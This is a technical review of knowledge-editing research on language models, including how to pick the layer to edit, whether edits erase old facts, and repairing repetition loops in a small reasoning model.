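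In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the most favourable claim for tracing. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken questions by passing sound through an audio encoder and then a language model. To trace a fact, they added noise to the part of the recording that contained the subject's name. They conclude that edits work better at layers and words with larger tracing effects.

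The table shows their combined editing score, out of 100, for the three layers with the largest tracing effects in each setting.

| Where they edited | Largest effect | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, first word of subject | 71.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Audio encoder, last word of subject | 71.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Language model, first word of subject | 51.8 | 32.3 | 51.5 |
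| Language model, last word of subject | 56.5 | 57.6 | 63.9 |

The layer with the largest tracing effect gave the best edits in only two of the four settings, both times by a tiny margin. The comparison also leaves out layers with small tracing effects, so we can't tell whether the layers it includes were better to edit than the rest. The results are better evidence that tracing can show which word to edit. In the audio encoder, the first word of the subject had a larger tracing effect than the last, and edits at the first word scored higher at all three layers. Tracing also found that the audio encoder and the language model both contribute to recall, and editing both scored higher (77.6) than editing only the audio encoder (71.4) or only the language model (64.1).

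Restricting training to the traced layers can help with other kinds of behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to train AI agents not to repeat mistakes. In one model, the traced layers had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million when training all layers. Across five model families, training only the traced layers helped in some cases but not others. Before running the final tests, the researchers predicted that they could tell when it would help from the depth of the peak in the tracing results, but this prediction failed.

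Most editors still use the early MLP layers that Meng and colleagues recommended, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). This default is consistent with the fact-by-fact results, which show that an editor gains little by tracing each new fact and moving the edit accordingly.

### Does an edit erase the old fact?

If a change in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute, an edited model may still contain the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by removing weights from edited models. They trained a mask that sets weights at certain positions in the edited matrix to zero, and applied the same mask to thousands of different edits. They trained it to make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights and keep the model's other predictions close to the original ones. Then they tried the mask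 on edits not used in training.

| Model | Editor | Weights removed from the matrix | Unseen edits reversed | Model's first choice same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen-2.5 | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5 | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

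An edit counts as reversed if the model again gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Without the mask, this happened in at most 7.2% of cases. The 82% for ROME in GPT-2 XL is about as high as it could be, since the unedited model preferred the true answer in only about 78% of Meng and colleagues' cases. (The two samples of facts differ.)

The mask only sets weights to zero and is the same for every fact, so it can't contain the old answers to facts outside its training set. The model must have kept the information needed to produce those answers. However, the test facts involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so the mask could have learned to favour typical answers to those kinds of question, which would inflate the results somewhat.

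Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to their effect on attention. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal at the subject, and attention heads in later layers attend to it so heavily that the old fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 0.045 for the true answer before editing and 0.87 for the new answer after a ROME edit. The mask removes the excess attention. Applying it before editing reduced the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on the weights it removes.

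ROME's formula suggests another reason why one mask works on so many facts. C is the same for every edit to a given layer, so C⁻¹k* tends to put the change in rarely used columns whatever the subject is. In the two-neuron example, setting the second column to zero would remove ten elevenths of the change. It would also remove whatever the column held before, but other text depends less on that column. Real keys don't line up so neatly with single columns, so this can be only part of the explanation.

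Other studies also find that edits suppress old facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared each layer's contribution to the old and new answers before and after editing. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the shift toward the new answer, although ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. Attention and MLP blocks in the middle layers together reduced support for the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that carefully designed prompts can make an edited model return to its original answer, and that attention in later layers helps bring back the old information.

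Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers from edited models without changing any weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the prompt, on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the prefix restored the original model's first choice for 80% of the test facts. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, restored 49%.

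The original model's first choice wasn't always correct, so these figures measure how often the old behaviour returned rather than how many true facts survived. The technique also improved factual recall in unedited models by 54% relative to normal prompting. Part of its effect may therefore come from better recall in general rather than from undoing the edit.

Overriding the old fact may be good enough when updating an outdated answer, but it is more of a problem when the edit is meant to remove personal information. A different prefix might also recover some of the old answers that this one did not.

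## Choosing where to edit from gradients

Tracing each fact is little help in choosing a layer to edit, but the choice still matters. An editor could try every layer on a sample of facts and keep the best one, but this takes many edits. Using gradients takes less compute, because one backward pass is enough to score all the layers. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn gradients into a score for each layer, and the layer with the best score can differ between them.

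### What an MLP gradient contains

As noted earlier, a weight's gradient is the activity at its input times the error signal at its output, which measures how fast the loss changes with that output. For a prompt with several tokens, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, write the gradient of an MLP matrix as a sum of such products, with activations x_t and error signals δ_t at each token t:

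gradient = Σ_t δ_t · x_tᵀ

If only one token contributes, the length of a layer's gradient is the length of its activations x times the length of its error signal δ. A layer with activations of length 20 and an error signal of length 0.1 has a gradient of length 2. A layer with activations of length 4 and an error signal of length 0.3 has a gradient of length only 1.2, although the loss is three times as sensitive to its output.

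Suppose an editor trains a model to answer "Paris". At the top of the network, the error signal is a weighted sum of the vectors for the possible next tokens. The weights are the errors p − y from the second section, so only "Paris" has a negative weight. A step against the gradient therefore moves the output of the block's second matrix toward the vector for "Paris". In the first matrix, the same step adds copies of the input activations to each neuron's weights, or subtracts them, which changes how strongly the neuron responds to that input. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

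One editor needs no backward pass. It adds the product of the vector for the new answer and the activations at the last token to the second matrix of one block. On 1,000 CounterFact facts, it worked about as well as ROME on the original prompts, but it did worse on reworded prompts and at keeping other answers unchanged.

Katz and colleagues also measured the size of the error signals in GPT-2 XL. The signals were close to zero for most tokens, but large for the subject's tokens in the first layers and for the last token of the prompt in roughly the second quarter of the layers. ROME computes its edit from the activations at the last token of the subject, so a layer can have a large gradient because of tokens that ROME doesn't target.

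### Three ways to score a layer

Let g_L be the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to the weights of layer L, and g′_L the gradient of the loss on the new answer. SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model), a method from 2024, uses only the new answer's gradient. The simplest rule of this kind picks the layer where that gradient is longest:

score = ‖g′_L‖

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which multiplies the two gradients and adds up the results over a sample of facts:

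score = Σ_facts g_L · g′_L

Attribution methods use this same gradient product to compare a training example with a query, but here it is restricted to one layer. The researchers argue that a good layer to edit should matter both for forgetting the old answer and for learning the new one. To support the claim about forgetting, they cite the experiment in which training only high-gradient weights removed memorised paragraphs.

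LGA also discards layers with outlying scores before it picks the highest, so it can reject a layer for scoring too high. For example, if the middle half of the layers score between 2 and 4, it discards any layer that scores above 6 or below 0.

The same three researchers' weight-adjusted gradient (WAG) multiplies each weight by its gradient on the new answer. To choose a layer, Datta and colleagues rank the absolute products of all the MLP weights in the model, giving the smallest rank 1, and take each layer's average:

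score = (1/n_L) · Σ_(i in L) rank of |θ_i · g′_i|

where n_L is the number of MLP weights in the layer. Ranks limit the effect of extreme weights. If one layer has products of 100, 1 and 0.5 and another has 2, 3 and 4, the second layer wins with an average rank of 4, compared with 3 for the first.

In the following invented model, with three layers of two weights each, each rule picks a different layer (leaving out LGA's filter for outliers).

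| Layer | Weights | New answer's gradient | Old answer's gradient | Length of new gradient | LGA product | WAG average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 6, 8 | 1, 0 | 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 5.5 |

### One layer for all facts

Before testing LGA, Datta and colleagues checked whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a version of ROME that works better with repeated edits. Their main measure, rewrite accuracy, is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly, given the prompt and the new answer's earlier tokens. Locality is the share of positions in unrelated text where the model's top prediction is the same before and after the edit.

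The table gives rewrite accuracy on four of the five datasets. The first number in each cell is the accuracy from editing each fact at its own best layer, and the second is from editing all facts at the best single layer.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.969 / 0.967 | 1.000 / 0.976 |
| WikiBio | 0.890 / 0.826 | 1.000 / 0.991 | 0.930 / 0.854 |
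| WikiRecent | 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.990 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.979 |
| CounterFact | 1.000 / 0.987 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Across the five datasets, the difference was statistically significant in 10 of 15 cases, but outside WikiBio the gaps in the table are at most 2.4 percentage points. Even these gaps overstate what a better rule for individual facts could gain, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing how every layer had performed, while a real rule would have to choose in advance.

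They call the best single layers "golden layers", but other layers often do nearly as well. They chose LLaMA2's layer for each of five datasets using a separate tenth of the data, and got layers 12, 18, 3, 12 and 2. The best layers on the remaining facts were 10, 13, 12, 19 and 4, but using the chosen layers instead lowered rewrite accuracy by less than one point on every dataset. The largest loss in any model was 4.4 points, for Gemma3 on ZSRE.

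The best layer also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, it was layer 19 for rewrite accuracy, 17 for reworded prompts, 29 for related questions that require a step of reasoning, and 47, the last layer, for locality. An edit that changes nothing has perfect locality, so locality may be high at the last layer because edits there have little effect.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about fixed layers. Its method picks a layer for each new fact without using gradients, favouring layers where the required change in output is small compared with the layer's activity and the size of its weights. When LLaMA3-8B received CounterFact edits in a long series of batches, editing a layer fixed in advance worked worst, editing the selected layer worked better, and editing the selected layer and its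 two neighbours worked best.

The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues took their fixed layer from ROME's settings rather than searching for the best one. They also made thousands of edits to the same model, while Datta and colleagues mostly tested one edit at a time. Spreading thousands of edits over several layers may limit the damage to each layer, even if one layer is enough for any single fact.

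### Does the old answer's gradient help?

The case for LGA looks strongest on WikiBio, where the new answer is a long statement from a biography. The table shows rewrite accuracy on this dataset. The third row is a simplified version of LGA that uses only the length of the new answer's gradient.

| How they chose the layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
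| SaLEM | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Length of the new answer's gradient | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| LGA | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Best single layer | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

SaLEM chose a very poor layer to edit in GPT-2 XL. Its locality was 0.26, compared with 0.57 for causal tracing and 0.56 for LGA, so the edits changed the model's top prediction at about three quarters of the positions where it should have stayed the same. On ZSRE, rewrite accuracy was 0.69 at SaLEM's layer and averaged 0.85 across three layers chosen at random. A layer with a large gradient can therefore be a worse place to edit than a random one.

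Datta and colleagues attribute LGA's advantage to combining the old and new answers. Averaged over the three models, LGA's overall score on WikiBio was 13.3% higher than SaLEM's, while the simplified version's was only 1.6% higher. (The overall score averages all of a dataset's available measures after rescaling them.) But LGA and the simplified version have identical results in LLaMA2 and Gemma3, so all of LGA's advantage over plain gradient length comes from GPT-2 XL. The comparison also covers only one dataset.

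Other details of the rules may matter too. SaLEM and the simplified version both use only the new answer's gradient, yet they selected different layers in LLaMA2, and editing those layers gave rewrite accuracies of 0.84 and 0.96. LGA's success could also come partly from its filter, which removes the layers with the most extreme scores. The researchers don't test LGA without the filter.

SaLEM did best on WikiRecent with GPT-2 XL for all three editing methods tested. With R-ROME, its overall score was 0.707, compared with 0.700 for LGA and 0.697 for causal tracing. With LLaMA2 on the same dataset, causal tracing came first by a similarly small margin. When the new answers were longer, free-form text, editing the layer SaLEM chose in Gemma3 scored 0.47, compared with 0.36 for the layer LGA chose.

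The researchers also made ten edits in a row to the same model, and report that LGA's overall score was on average 511% higher than SaLEM's. That average is a poor guide to a typical case because SaLEM's score in GPT-2 XL was close to zero on some datasets, such as WikiCounterFact, where it scored 0.012 and LGA scored 0.650. In LLaMA2 on WikiBio, SaLEM scored higher than LGA, 0.76 to 0.73.

Still, Datta and colleagues show that gradients can be a useful shortcut for choosing which layer to edit. On ZSRE, LGA's overall score was 3 to 8 points higher than the average of three random layers in all three models. In GPT-2 XL, LGA was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster than trying them all.

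### The smallest update and the best edit

Datta and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for LGA. Suppose an edit Δ to layer L has to lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount s. To first order, this requires g′_L · Δ = −s. The shortest Δ that satisfies the condition points directly against the gradient and has length

s / ‖g′_L‖

The required update is therefore smallest in the layer where the new answer's gradient is longest. This result doesn't depend on the old answer, so the argument so far supports choosing the layer by gradient length alone.

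The old answer enters only when the researchers replace this exact value with an upper limit. The product g_L · g′_L can't exceed ‖g_L‖ · ‖g′_L‖. If G is the length of the longest old-answer gradient in any layer, the smallest update is therefore at most

s · G / (g_L · g′_L)

whenever the product is positive. A high LGA score guarantees a low limit, but a layer with a high limit may still need only a small update. In the invented model, G is 5. With s = 1, the limits for layers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.83, 0.20 and 2.5, so LGA picks layer 2. The updates they actually need are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.71, so layer 1 needs the smallest. Anyone who can compute the limit can also compute the exact value, because both use the new answer's gradient.

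A large positive product is also a problem for editing because, as in data attribution, it means that a small training step on one answer makes the other more likely too. Training on the new answer then raises the probability of the old one. Both can become more likely if the probability of other answers falls. For example, suppose Seattle and Portland each have a probability of 0.1 and Denver has 0.8. The errors are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) when Seattle is the target and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8) when Portland is, and their product is +0.46. With the first section's probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the product is −0.22, because the two answers hold almost all the probability and raising one mainly lowers the other. These products are calculated at the logits. Within a layer, the product also depends on how the layer's weights affect each logit.

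First-order reasoning may not suit ROME. Raising the new answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 6.9 to 0.01, and the gradient changes greatly along the way. ROME therefore takes many gradient steps to find the value that the block should output, so the gradient at the starting point is only a rough guide to the final change.

ROME also doesn't minimize the size of the weight change. In the two-neuron example from the last section, ROME changes the weights by 0.91 times the length of r, compared with 0.71 times for the gradient step, but it disturbs other keys only a third as much.

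Gradient length also depends on how the network divides scale between its matrices. If a neuron's activation in a gated model such as LLaMA2 is made ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, ROME's change to those weights also becomes ten times smaller, so the edited model gives exactly the same answers as it would without the rescaling. The rescaling can therefore change where a layer ranks by gradient length or LGA without affecting how well ROME works there.

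### Multiplying the gradient by the weight

WAG avoids this last problem, because rescaling doesn't change gradient times weight. Datta and colleagues tested WAG with R-ROME on four datasets with LLaMA3.2-3B and Gemma3-12B, again choosing layers from a separate tenth of the facts. The overall score was 3.4% higher on average than with causal tracing.

The whole gain over causal tracing came from Gemma3, where WAG raised the score from 0.751 to 0.810 on ZSRE and from 0.576 to 0.621 on WikiCounterFact. On LLaMA3.2, WAG scored slightly higher than causal tracing on two datasets, the same on a third and lower on WikiBio (0.803 compared with 0.814), and the two methods' averages over the four datasets were almost identical.

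The researchers didn't compare WAG with LGA or SaLEM, but in the one setting their two papers share, Gemma3 on ZSRE, both report a score of 0.751 for causal tracing, so the other scores there are probably comparable too. The layer chosen by WAG scored 0.810 and the one chosen by LGA scored 0.782, while the best single layer scored 0.826. This one case favours including the weight. A proper test would compare layers chosen by gradient length, LGA and WAG in the same models.

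### Repairing repetition loops

Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, edited a model to change a behaviour instead of a fact. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. It does this on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of maths questions, and answers only 7.9% correctly. In an earlier study, an AI agent had repaired the model by rewriting parts of the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19. In Salloum and Ali's tests, the agent's version scored 51.7%, and their own edit to the same two layers scored 54.6%.

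They also looked for a way to find these layers without the agent. Their scan uses only forward passes. It compares the model's internal states in loops, in productive text and at the end of successful reasoning, and combines the differences into a direction u that points toward looping and away from finishing. Each layer's score is

u · (average MLP output in loops − average MLP output in productive text)

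Layers 23, 19 and 15 scored far higher than the others. The agent chose layers 19 and 15, but not layer 23, the last one. A gradient method instead ranked layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 highest. It estimated how removing each MLP block's output would affect the probability of continuing a loop.

The gradient method missed the layers where edits are known to work, but its own choices may also work, since Salloum and Ali don't report editing only the four layers it chose. They also decided to exclude the last layer after seeing the scores and knowing which layers the agent had chosen. The same rule selected layers 15 and 19 in the larger Qwen3.5-2B, and editing them raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 21.6% to 69.4%. However, both models use full attention only in every fourth layer, and the three highest-scoring layers in each were full-attention layers. Adding layer 14 in the larger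 model and making the edit stronger gave 71.8%, which isn't a statistically significant improvement.

The gradient method estimated the effect of removing a block's output, whereas the edits to the smaller model changed the output along u by more than six times its original size, so that the blocks pushed strongly away from looping. A layer can be a good place to add such a push even if removing its normal output would have little effect.

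Within the two layers, the repair didn't depend on one particular set of weights. Salloum and Ali changed about 113,000 weights, or 1.5% of the two matrices they edited, using only sign flips and multiplication or division by 2 or 4. They also tried an edit that used a formula much like ROME's and changed 7 million weights, or 96%. On 128 practice problems, the model scored 57.0% with the first edit and 57.8% with the second.
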